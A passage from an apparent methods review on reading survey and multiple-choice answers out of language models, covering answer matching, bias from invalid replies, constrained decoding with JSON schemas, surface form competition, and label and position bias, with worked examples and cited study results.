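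If the second model assigns survey replies that choose nothing to the option it would pick itself, it will bias the results towards its own answers, and a survey has no answer key that could reveal this. The experiments don't test opinion questions, so this is only a plausible risk. A researcher can check for it by giving the second model replies that choose nothing and counting how many it assigns to an option.

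Using the second model only as a last resort limits the errors it can introduce. *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (Ghahroodi, Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Persian school exam questions with pictures, applies search patterns first. The patterns find nothing in about half of the replies, and GPT-4o-mini then infers the choice or reports that there is none. For exact-text selection, the equivalent would be exact comparison, then normalisation, then a model for whatever remains. The remaining replies are likely to be the ambiguous ones, so the model's error rate on them may well be higher than its average.

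### Letting the model answer freely first

Another approach lets the model answer in its own words first, then matches that reply to an option. Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *You May Speak Freely*, ask a model an open question about a picture, such as which species of bird it shows. They then give the same model its reply and a list of permitted names, without the picture, and ask which name the reply indicates. Software restricts this second answer to names on the list.

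The tests used seven image collections, each with 100 to 1,486 permitted names, with results averaged over 15 wordings of the question. Compared with choosing a name directly with the same block in place, answering in two steps raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 56.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 37.0% to 45.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and from 17.1% to 24.0% for InternVL3-8B.

However, these first-step questions didn't include the list of names, whereas a prompt for exact-text selection always includes its options. When Lawrence and colleagues added the list to the question, the average gain on birds and flowers was only 2.8 points for Qwen and 0.8 for InternVL, though Llama still gained 27. The benefit may therefore be small for a question with four short options, depending on the model.

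The second step worked well for two of the models. On a hand-labelled set of replies that clearly named something on the list, Qwen returned the right name 97.9% of the time, InternVL 93.3% and Llama 79.0%. Lawrence and colleagues also had each model restate the answer without the block and compared the text exactly with the listed names. This succeeded 81.6% of the time for Qwen, 67.6% for InternVL and 28.2% for Llama, probably because the models added phrases such as "The species is" or gave scientific names.

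Leaving out the picture has the advantage that the second step can't identify the bird again. In a text survey, the researcher could similarly leave out the question, although the options would usually reveal most of it.

The method has trouble with answers that fit no option. In the labelled sample, about 35% of the free replies named something that wasn't on the list, and the second step had to return a listed name anyway. If a model answered the riverside question with "Charge drivers a toll", the second step would assign that reply to one of the four options. Adding "none of these" to the list in the second step would let the researcher count such replies separately.

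### How invalid replies bias a result

Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies to the riverside question, split evenly between closing the road and keeping it open. The software discards 2% of the replies on one side and 20% on the other, perhaps because the model rewords the second side's options more often. That leaves 490 and 400 replies, so the reported split is 55% to 45%.

More generally, let p be the true share of replies on the first side, a the fraction of those replies that the software accepts, and b the fraction it accepts on the other side. Then

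measured share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a and b are equal, they cancel out, so a rule that discards half of the replies on both sides makes the sample smaller but doesn't bias the result. A rule that discards 11% overall, as in the example, can turn a tie into a ten-point lead if it discards more replies from one side than the other.

The overall invalid rate therefore limits the possible size of the bias but doesn't determine it. In the example, the 110 discarded replies could all belong to the first side or all to the second, so the first side's true share must lie between 49% and 60%.

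Invalid rates can differ widely between the groups a researcher wants to compare. In tests by Stroligo and colleagues, annotators could match every questionnaire reply from Gemini 3 Pro to an option, but they couldn't match 38% of the replies from the small model Zephyr 7B. They also couldn't match 36% of Gemini's replies to the exam questions, where the prompt didn't tell the model to keep to the listed options.

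Swastik R (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, shows how much the matching method can matter. The study tested eight models on 980 science and mathematics questions about pictures, in English and in machine translations into six Indian languages. The scoring program looked for a letter or a number and counted a reply without one as wrong.

For Aya-Vision-8B, the program found no answer in 9.1% of the English replies. The failure rate was 21.9% for three Indo-Aryan languages (Hindi, Bengali and Marathi) and 54.3% for three Dravidian languages (Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). The model's accuracy was 13.2 percentage points lower in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones. When Swastik R left out the failed replies, this gap shrank to 4.5 points. Scoring them instead at 28.4%, the accuracy expected from guessing, reduced it to 4.1 points.

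The Dravidian failure rate was 32.4 points higher than the Indo-Aryan one. If 28.4% of the failed replies contained a correct answer that the program missed, this difference accounts for about 9.2 points of the gap (0.324 × 28.4). If 40% did, it accounts for 13.0 points, nearly all of the gap. Rescoring can't show which figure is closer to the truth, so someone has to read the failed replies.

Leaving out failures doesn't always shrink the gap. It widened the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 3.0 to 4.4 points, and for Qwen3-VL-30B, a 2.4-point gap became a half-point gap in the other direction.

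In the same study, the answer key for 114 questions held the text of an option instead of its letter. Translation had altered many of these options, for example from "6cm" to "6 cm", so they no longer matched the key, and one of the two scoring programs could not credit even a correct choice. That program could credit all 114 questions in English but only 24 or 25 of them in each Indian language. Swastik R estimates that this increased the measured loss of accuracy by as much as 9.2 points for some models.

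### Discarding, retrying or counting as wrong

Discarding invalid replies is the simplest policy. It gives a fair estimate if failures are equally common for every option, which would not be the case if the model reworded some options more often than others.

Counting invalid replies as wrong suits an exam better than a survey. It gives the lowest accuracy consistent with the replies, and it measures knowledge and the ability to follow the format together. That may be the right measure for someone using the model in software that can't read a badly formatted reply, but it is misleading for someone who wants to measure the model's knowledge alone.

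An opinion survey has no wrong answers, so the nearest equivalent is to report invalid replies as a separate category. The example's results are then 49% for one option, 40% for the other and 11% invalid. Readers can see how much is missing and work out the range.

Retrying failed attempts eventually gets an answer to every question, but it doesn't remove the bias. If the researcher asks one model the same question 1,000 times and repeats each failed attempt until it succeeds, replies on the second side still fail 20% of the time, so they still go missing more often. The expected result is 551 to 449, the same 55% to 45% split as before. The bias is also harder to notice because the final sample has no missing answers.

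Retries work much better when each reply stands for a different simulated person with a stable opinion. Suppose 500 people favour each side, and each attempt fails independently at the same rates as before. After three attempts, only about 4 of the 500 people on the second side still have no valid answer (0.2³ = 0.8%), and almost nobody on the first side is missing, so the result is very close to even. But further attempts won't help if a particular persona always leads the model to reword its option.

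Each retry also has to differ from the previous attempt, because a model that always picks the most probable token will usually repeat its invalid reply. The researcher can sample at random instead, or add a message that the previous answer wasn't on the list. The message may change the model's choice as well as its wording. To measure this effect, the researcher could also retry replies that were already valid and compare the first and second answers.

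Refusals need separate treatment, because they may be the model's real response to the question. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and added strict instructions to reduce refusals. This yields more usable data, but a model that would normally decline to answer now contributes a score. If the software retries until it gets an option, the record loses both refusals and small copying errors such as a missing comma, so the software should save every failed reply along with the one it accepts.

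## Forcing the output to be one of the options

Constrained decoding prevents most matching problems by letting the model write only a listed option. At each step of generation, the software blocks every token that would take the answer off the list. This makes paraphrases and nearly all copying errors impossible, but some replies that would have been invalid become valid answers naming an option the model didn't favour.

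### How the block works

For the riverside question, the researcher sends a schema along with the prompt:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "answer": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": [
        "Close it every weekend",
        "Close it on summer weekends only",
        "Keep it open, but lower the speed limit",
        "Keep it open"
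      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The software turns the four strings in the enum into a tree, where options share a branch for as long as their tokens agree:

```text
start
├─ Close it
│   ├─ every weekend
│   └─ on summer weekends only
└─ Keep it open
    ├─ (end of answer)
    └─ , but lower the speed limit
```

At each step, the software checks which tokens continue a branch from the current position. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

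new probability of an allowed token = its old probability / sum of the old probabilities of all allowed tokens

Suppose the model has written "Close it" and gives "at" a probability of 0.50, "on" 0.20, "every" 0.05 and all other tokens 0.25 together. Only "on" and "every" continue a branch, so the model can no longer write "Close it at weekends in summer". Dividing the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.25, raises "on" to 0.80 and "every" to 0.20. After "on", the tree has only one branch, so "summer" gets a probability of 1 even if the model gave it a low probability. The model's probabilities affect the output only at the three forks, and the software in effect determines the rest.

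*Grammar-constrained decoding* generalizes this method to outputs too varied to list. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a parser that reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The method needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step. Companies such as OpenAI didn't share these probabilities, so users of commercial models had to wait for the companies to apply the constraint themselves.

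In August 2024, OpenAI introduced a way to force its API's output to follow a schema. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas scored 93% on an internal benchmark, and that blocking invalid tokens raised the score to 100%. OpenAI also warned that the values inside a valid object can still be wrong.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic guarantee

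In its current guide, OpenAI promises that replies will always follow the schema and tells developers not to worry about invalid enum values. It lists two exceptions: the model may refuse a request for safety reasons, in which case the reply has a separate "refusal" field, or it may reach the token limit before finishing the object. A schema can hold up to 1,000 enum values, far more than most surveys need.

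Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for Claude's equivalent feature, lists the same two exceptions and adds a third that matters more for exact-text selection. Claude may capitalise an enum value differently from the listed string, typically at the start of a word after a space. The riverside answer could therefore come back as "Close it on Summer weekends only", with no error message. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing enum values, so a researcher who uses constrained decoding still needs some normalisation.

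Refusals are easy to miss because Anthropic returns them with the status code of a successful request, so a program should check why the model stopped before it reads the answer. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

When the reasoning field comes first, a long reason can use up the token limit and cut the reply off before the answer. If the model writes longer reasons for some options than for others, the missing answers will bias the result.

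An open model whose output is restricted to the four options cannot refuse, so it has to return an option even when it would otherwise have written "I'd rather not take sides." This could distort a comparison with a commercial model that returns refusals separately from its answers.

### How a valid answer can be the wrong one

The table below shows invented probabilities for a model's replies when nothing is blocked. The last column shows what remains when the software blocks every reply that isn't on the list and samples from the rest.

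| Unconstrained reply | Option it expresses | Probability | After the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only in summer" | Close it on summer weekends only | 0.40 | 0 |
| "Close it on summer weekends only" | Close it on summer weekends only | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| "Close it every weekend" | Close it every weekend | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| "Shut it every weekend" | Close it every weekend | 0.05 | 0 |
| "Keep it open" | Keep it open | 0.25 | 0.45 |
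| "Keep it open, but lower the speed limit" | Keep it open, but lower the speed limit | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Phrases that mean the summer closure have a total probability of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for "Keep it open". But 0.40 of the 0.50 belongs to a phrase that isn't on the list.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would start with "Only" if it were allowed. With "Only" blocked, it takes "Keep" at 0.35 over "Close" at 0.20. After "Keep it open", ending the answer has a weight of 0.25 and the comma 0.10, so the answer ends there. The software returns "Keep it open", which exactly matches one of the options but has half the support of the summer closure.

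Random sampling does no better on average, since it returns the summer closure 18% of the time. Leaving the model unconstrained and retrying until it produces a listed string gives the same percentages here, because both methods discard "Only in summer" and "Shut it every weekend" and keep the proportions of the rest. Constrained decoding needs one attempt instead of an average of 1.8, but it produces no invalid replies, so the researcher can't see that 45% of the probability was on unlisted wordings.

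### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem after the different wordings, or surface forms, that can express one idea. All possible strings share a total probability of 1, so each wording takes probability away from the others, which puts an option with many natural paraphrases at a disadvantage. In the paper's example, the question is what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model is much more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't listed, so "Whirlpool bath" can end up with less probability than "Puddle".

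*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a way to measure the competition:

competition = sum over all options of (probability of all wordings of the option − probability of the listed wording)

For the riverside question this is (0.50 − 0.10) + (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.45, since the other two options have no competing wordings. The paper also states that competition can't change the winner if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two listed strings. Here 0.45 lies outside the list and the gap is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, so a wrong result is possible.

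Listing the options in the prompt shrinks this effect. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a question without the list and scored each possible answer as a continuation. A prompt for exact-text selection lists the permitted wordings and tells the model to copy one. Suppose this moves most of the probability of "Only in summer" to the listed option, which rises to 0.46, and leaves a total of only 0.05 outside the list. If "Keep it open" stays at 0.25, the gap between the top two is 0.21, which is more than the probability outside the list, so competition can't reverse the result.

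For the same reason, a researcher should list the options in the prompt as well as in the schema. Anthropic adds an explanation of the format to the prompt, which may well include the enum, but software that only masks tokens gives the model no advance information about the options. Even when the model has seen the options, putting more probability on the listed strings doesn't always produce a better answer, as the title of the 2023 paper says.

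Holtzman and colleagues' own remedy is to divide out how common each wording is. Their score for an option is

score = probability of the option after the question / probability of the option after a neutral phrase

For a set of common-sense questions, the neutral phrase was "? the answer is:". A rare string such as "Whirlpool bath" has a tiny probability after that phrase, so even a modest probability after the question gives it a high score.

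The results were good overall but uneven. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters).

| Questions | Plain probability | Average per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
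| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

To check that competition between wordings caused the gains, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions. They measured how probable each option made the premise. Because every score was then for the same string, wordings could not compete, and all the scoring methods did well.

The correction seems less suited to opinions. Suppose that after a neutral phrase the model gives "Keep it open" a probability of 0.05, the summer option 0.001 and the speed-limit option 0.0001. Dividing the earlier probabilities by these gives scores of 5, 100 and 1,000. The summer closure now scores higher than "Keep it open", as it should, but the speed-limit option scores highest, although its probability by meaning was only 0.10. The score measures how much the question raised the probability of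 a string, which is useful for finding a right answer but can exaggerate support for a long, unusual option in a poll.

### Correcting the probabilities at each step

Blocking tokens one step at a time can cause a second distortion. Suppose the popular paraphrase had been "Close it in summer" instead of "Only in summer", with the same probability of 0.40. The first word "Close" would then have a probability of 0.60, because two listed options also start with it. The block doesn't rule out the paraphrase until the word "in", after the model has written "Close it". All of the paraphrase's probability therefore goes to the two options that begin with those words.

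Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed that constrained decoding can distort a model's probabilities in this way. They took as their target the model's own probabilities for the valid strings, rescaled to add up to 1. To reach it, the software has to weigh each token by the chance that the model, left alone, would go on to finish a valid string. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, Park and colleagues call that chance expected future grammaticality. The corrected rule is

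new probability of a token ∝ its old probability × chance of a valid ending after it

In the changed example, "Close" has a probability of 0.60, but only a third of that probability leads to a listed option. "Keep" has a probability of 0.35 and always leads to a listed option. The corrected method therefore gives "Close" a weight of 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20 and "Keep" a weight of 0.35, so it starts with "Keep" 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the ordinary block.

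| Option | By meaning | Ordinary block | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close it on summer weekends only | 50% | 31.6% | 18.2% |
| Close it every weekend | 15% | 31.6% | 18.2% |
| Keep it open | 25% | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| Keep it open, but lower the speed limit | 10% | 10.5% | 18.2% |

The correction works as Park and colleagues designed it, but here it moves the result further from the meaning of the model's unconstrained reply. The ordinary block gave some of the paraphrase's probability to the summer option by luck, because the two start with the same words, and gave just as much to "Close it every weekend". The corrected method doesn't count the paraphrase's probability toward any option. In the original example, where the paraphrase started with "Only", the correction would change nothing, since every reply that started with "Close" or "Keep" was already valid. The correction deals with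 replies that start validly but end invalidly, which is a different problem from surface form competition.

The chance of a valid ending is hard to calculate for a grammar that permits arbitrarily long strings, such as a programming language. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it by repeated sampling. It starts like ordinary constrained decoding, but records each dead end and subtracts its probability when sampling again. The samples approach the target distribution as the record grows. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this can take very long when a large share of strings is invalid, because the number of dead ends grows exponentially with the length of the text.

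In tests on code generation and structured language tasks, Park and colleagues found that ASAp often produced outputs to which the model assigned higher probability. Newer work suggests that this doesn't always make the outputs better. *GrammarRL* (2026) compared several sampling methods that correct for blocking invalid tokens, with ten candidates each. On one task, none of them clearly improved on greedy decoding, which scored 0.339, and one scored only 0.236. A model trained with the grammar in place scored about 0.55. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) tries a correction that needs less compute. It uses 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar to learn how likely each parser state is to lead to valid text.

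When the list is short, a researcher who can read token probabilities doesn't need to constrain the output. They can multiply the token probabilities along each of the four options and rescale the four products to sum to 1. Each product has to include the probability of the closing quotation mark, because otherwise the product for "Keep it open" will also include the probability of the longer option that starts with the same words.

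### Eight ways to get a survey answer

The examples so far use invented probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues provide the largest body of real evidence on forced answers, with their 32 million simulated responses from ten models. Their models predicted the votes of 4,270 Americans in 2016 and of 1,976 and 6,771 Germans in 2017 and 2025, as well as the answers of 500 Americans to seven questions about social change. The lists had between 3 and 10 options. The eight methods were:

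- First-Token Probabilities: read the probabilities of the first token and add up those that point to the same option.
- First-Token Restricted: the same, but block every token that doesn't belong to an option.
- Answer Prefix: the same again, after a fixed opening such as "My answer is".
- Restricted Choice: return a JSON object with one listed option, enforced by a schema.
- Restricted Reasoning: the same, with a free reasoning field before the option.
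- Verbalized Distribution: return a JSON object with a probability for every option.
- Open-Ended Classification: answer freely, then have the same model assign the reply to an option.
- Open-Ended Distribution: answer freely, then have the same model turn the reply into probabilities for all options.

Ahnert and colleagues scored individual predictions with macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. For each option, it combines the share of predictions of that option that were right with the share of its actual supporters that the model identified. It then averages over the options, so a small party counts as much as a large one. They fitted a regression to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the model and of how the list was presented. The coefficients below show how much each method changed the score compared with First-Token Probabilities.

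| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | Social change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Token Restricted | +0.082 | +0.051 | +0.066* | −0.032 |
| Answer Prefix | +0.013* | +0.069 | +0.059* | −0.021 |
| Restricted Choice | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.218 | +0.015* |
| Restricted Reasoning | +0.138 | +0.219 | +0.196 | +0.052 |
| Verbalized Distribution | +0.118 | +0.233 | +0.216 | +0.011* |
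| Open-Ended Classification | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.184 | +0.037 |
| Open-Ended Distribution | +0.114 | +0.212 | +0.177 | +0.018 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Adding a reasoning field lowered the score by 0.010 to 0.023 on the three votes and raised it by 0.037 on the questions about social change. The loss on the votes was small compared with the gain from using either JSON method. On social change, only the version with a reasoning field brought a significant gain. Two of the models, versions of Qwen 3, could also produce hidden reasoning, which didn't consistently help either.

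The reasoning field did somewhat better when Ahnert and colleagues compared whole groups, such as women or the residents of one state. They measured the distance between each group's simulated and real answer distributions, so lower coefficients are better. Restricted Reasoning beat Restricted Choice on both German votes (−0.197 against −0.165, and −0.312 against −0.287) and on social change (−0.010 against +0.012), but not on the American vote (+0.061 against +0.045). Verbalized Distribution was the only method that reduced the distance on all four surveys, though the small reduction on the American vote wasn't significant.

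On the three votes, free answers that a model then sorted into options did slightly worse than Restricted Choice. If forcing the output to be one of the options badly distorted answers, the free answers would probably have done better. This is some evidence that surface form competition is mild when the model knows the options, although sorting the free answers introduces errors too.

The study can't show how much of the gain comes from blocking tokens, because both JSON methods also include instructions about the format and Ahnert and colleagues didn't run them without the block. In the nearest comparison, between the first two methods in the list, adding the block helped on the votes and hurt on social change. First-token methods also produced more invalid responses, especially with reasoning models, and Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid responses as wrong.

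The methods also differed in how consistent their answers stayed when the list changed. The next table shows how well answers agreed across text and letter versions of the list in both orders, from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). It lists the methods with the most stable answers in large models first.

| Method | 32–70 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 1–3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Ended Classification | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
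| Restricted Choice | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Restricted Reasoning | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Open-Ended Distribution | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Verbalized Distribution | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| First-Token Restricted | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Answer Prefix | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| First-Token Probabilities | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Writing a reason first made the choice slightly less stable in every size class. This may be because each presentation produces a somewhat different reason, which then influences the answer. Model size mattered much more than the reasoning field. With models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method averaged more than 0.34.

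Ahnert and colleagues recommend trying the JSON methods first, partly because they need far less computation than free answers. Their advice is about predicting people's political attitudes, and they leave open whether it applies to other uses of closed questions, such as studying a model's own values.

### Valid orders that are still wrong

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested the same prompts with and without an enforced schema, a comparison missing from the survey study. The task was to turn a restaurant customer's request into a JSON order. Li wrote 300 test requests for a menu of seven items and gave them to four open models in both modes, for 2,400 calls. The prompt included the schema as text in both modes, so only the enforcement differed.

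An order counted as correct only if every item, size, quantity, change and dietary restriction matched the expected answer. The model's acceptance of an order was unsafe if the order contained something unavailable or in conflict with the customer's diet or allergies. The table gives percentages without and then with enforcement.

| Model | Follows the schema | Correct order | Change in correct orders (95% interval) | Unsafe acceptance |
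|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 → 100 | 83.0 → 81.3 | −1.7 (−5.0 to +1.7) | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 → 100 | 31.3 → 30.7 | −0.7 (−3.3 to +2.0) | 15.0 → 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 → 100 | 31.7 → 36.0 | +4.3 (−0.7 to +9.3) | 13.3 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7 → 100 | 0.0 → 2.0 | +2.0 (+0.7 to +3.7) | 45.0 → 41.7 |

Llama is the most informative case, because it often broke the schema when nothing enforced it. Enforcement turned almost a third of its orders from invalid to valid, but the share of correct orders rose by only 4.3 points, which could be due to chance.

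The status field is the closest thing to exact-text selection in this task. The model chooses among "accepted", "needs_clarification" and "rejected_safety". Enforcement changed the share of correct statuses by one percentage point or less for three models, but lowered Llama's from 74.3% to 69.7%. The correct status was "accepted" for six of the ten kinds of request, so a model that accepted everything would score 60%. Gemma scored 60.0% without enforcement and 61.0% with it.

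Accuracy changed more on some types of request than it did on average. Llama's share of correct orders rose from 20% to 63% on requests to leave something out, such as an ingredient, and fell from 97% to 77% on requests that conflicted with a diet. Each figure comes from only 30 requests built from templates, so a few similar sentences could account for much of the change. Still, the results suggest that enforcing a schema can change which answers a model gets right even when the total barely changes.

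*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when 21 models extracted facts from documents into JSON. In the combined results for text, images and audio, 99.3% of GPT-5.4's replies followed the schema, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the expected ones. Some mismatches may be differences in wording, because a model got no credit for writing "United States" where the answer key had "American". An enum would prevent that mistake, but a model could still pick the wrong country.

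### When no option fits

Suppose a model's most likely answer to the riverside question is "Charge drivers a toll", which is not one of the four options. Without a block, it would write that answer with a probability of 60%, "Keep it open" with 16%, the speed-limit option with 12%, the summer closure with 8% and the closure every weekend with 4%. The block removes the toll and rescales the other four to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. In a survey, 70% of the model's answers would then favour keeping the road open, though without the block most of them would have proposed a toll.

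OpenAI describes a related risk in its guide. The model always tries to follow the schema, so it may make up values when the input has nothing to do with the fields. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to return empty values or a particular sentence in such cases. With an enum, the schema must also list that fallback answer. If the prompt tells the model to answer "None of these" but the schema lists only the four options, the software blocks "None" at the first token and the model has to pick one of the four.

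The opposite mistake is to add "None of these" to the schema but not to the prompt. The model is then unlikely to write those exact words. If they take 0.01 of the toll's probability, blocking all other outputs raises this to 0.01 / 0.41, or about 2%, and the toll still disappears. When "None of these" is in both places, the model may move most of the toll's 0.60 to it. In the best case, all of it moves, and the survey reports 60% for "None of these" and leaves the other four options at their original 16%, 12%, 8% and 4%.

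It is less clear how often models use such an exit when they should. In Li's study, the schema and the prompt both offered "needs_clarification", but the four models still accepted 51.7% of orders for items that weren't on the menu with enforcement, and 58.3% without it. Qwen, for example, accepted a burger with pineapple, which wasn't a permitted addition. GPT-OSS handled all of these orders correctly and Gemma handled none, so having an exit mattered less than recognizing when it applied.

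The value comparisons by Mahajan and colleagues suggest the opposite, since all 24 of their models gave neutral replies in roughly half of the cases or more. Training probably explains the difference. Developers train assistants to carry out requests, which favours accepting an order, and to avoid taking sides, which favours "it depends". A political question about a road is closer to the second case, so some models that lean towards a listed option might well take an exit if offered one.

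The wording of the opt-out option matters too. "None of these" fits a model whose answer is unlisted, such as a toll, "It depends" fits one whose answer depends on the traffic, and "I don't know" fits one with no view. If the list includes only one of these, it will collect all three kinds of reply. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that models often give "I don't know" a high probability even when a better answer exists, so a model may choose a generic opt-out because the phrase is common.

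Neither Li nor Ahnert and colleagues measured the effect of adding an option such as "None of these" to an otherwise identical list. A small trial could measure it for a particular model. The researcher would write some questions that one option clearly answers and some that no option answers, and run each with and without "None of these". With that option present, the researcher would count how often the model picks it on the first kind of question, which loses a usable answer, and how often the model picks a different option on the second kind, which gives an unsuitable one. A free-text field after the answer, where the model can give its own proposal, would also show whether it would have suggested a toll.

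## Asking for a letter or number instead of the text

Putting a label in front of each option lets the model answer with a single token:

```text
A. Close it every weekend
B. Close it on summer weekends only
C. Keep it open, but lower the speed limit
D. Keep it open
```

A model that answers with only a letter can't paraphrase the option. It can't drop the comma in the third option, or turn that option into the fourth by stopping early. But it has to track which letter stands for which option, and if it mixes them up, the reply still looks valid.

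### Binding a label to its option

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this extra skill symbol binding and measures it by reordering the options. A model that binds well still picks the same option and gives that option's new letter.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for this step inside two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal states at different points in the prompt. Just after the last option, a classifier could identify the option the model would choose. When they reassigned the letters at random but left the texts in place, the state at that point still revealed the position of the chosen text but not its new letter, which became readable only near the answer. The models seem to pick an option first and look up its letter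 afterwards, so the lookup can fail even when the choice was sound.

It's unclear how often models reason towards one option but give the letter of another. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, print a reply in which Gemma 3 does this. When the options are unlabelled and the model is asked for the full text, it gives the answer its reasoning supports. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports that about 9% of a Llama model's multiple-choice outputs named the wrong option after a valid calculation. However, it attributes these to errors in converting decimals or units, so they aren't purely failures to match an answer to its label.

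### Telling label bias from position bias

Label bias is a tendency to choose a particular label, such as "A", regardless of which option it marks. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. In an ordinary list the two look the same, because A always comes first. To separate them, a researcher has to change either the labels or the positions while keeping the other fixed.

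| Change to the list | What happens to "Keep it open" | Bias it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the texts, leave the labels | Was D and last, now A and first | Either or both |
| Shuffle the labels, leave the texts | Was D, now perhaps B; still last | Label |
| Reverse the texts along with their labels | Still D, now first | Position |
| Remove the labels, reverse the texts | No label, now first | Position |

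*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early measurements, from tests of 20 models. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original order. Moving every correct answer to A raised the score to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 60.9% with the correct answers at D to 74.2% with them at C.

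To measure the bias, Zheng and colleagues grouped the questions by the label of the correct answer, calculated the model's accuracy in each group, and took the standard deviation of these accuracies. The standard deviation should be close to zero for an unbiased model. They then shuffled or removed the labels to find the cause of the bias. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

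| Labels | MMLU: spread | MMLU: accuracy | ARC: spread | ARC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Shuffling the labels, which breaks the link between label and position, barely changed the spread. Removing the labels cut the spread by more than four fifths, so most of this model's bias was towards particular letters. Several other models kept a pronounced position bias without labels, and the spread rose slightly for two Llama 2 models.

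The last row of the table is close to exact-text selection, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option. Its accuracy fell by half a point on one exam and rose by 0.6 points on the other. Zheng and colleagues still advise against removing labels, because doing so usually lowered accuracy. But they scored the open models by the probability of each option's text, which brings back surface form competition, so those losses are weak evidence about models that write the text.

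### Correcting for the bias

Zheng and colleagues' own remedy, PriDe, keeps the labels and divides out the model's preference for them. It assumes that

probability of a label ∝ preference for the label × belief in the option it stands for

To estimate the model's preference for certain labels, the researcher takes a small sample of questions and rotates the options so that each one appears once under every label. Averaging the log probabilities for each label cancels out the effect of the options and leaves the preference.

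Suppose the model gives the riverside labels A to D probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and its estimated preferences for those labels are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Dividing each probability by the matching preference gives 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which rescale to 25%, 37.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The summer closure (B) then replaces the closure every weekend (A) as the most probable answer.

This corrects a lopsided preference for letters but doesn't make individual choices much steadier. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models or versions of them on 12 benchmarks, asking each question once per rotation. They prove that

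unevenness of the letters chosen = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions where the chosen option changes when the options are rotated, and the skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. The total is the product of the two, so a model that flips on 60% of questions with a skew of 0.05 gets the same total, 0.03, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.30. Both can be measured on questions that have no correct answer, such as survey questions.

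Dividing out the model's preference for certain labels mainly reduced the skew and prevented almost none of the flips. Combining each option order with its reverse cut the number of questions that flipped by about a third, though partly because the model settled on the same wrong option. Flips were most common when the top two options had similar probabilities.

### Measurements on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on newer models with hidden reasoning switched off. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst placement of the correct answer.

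| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
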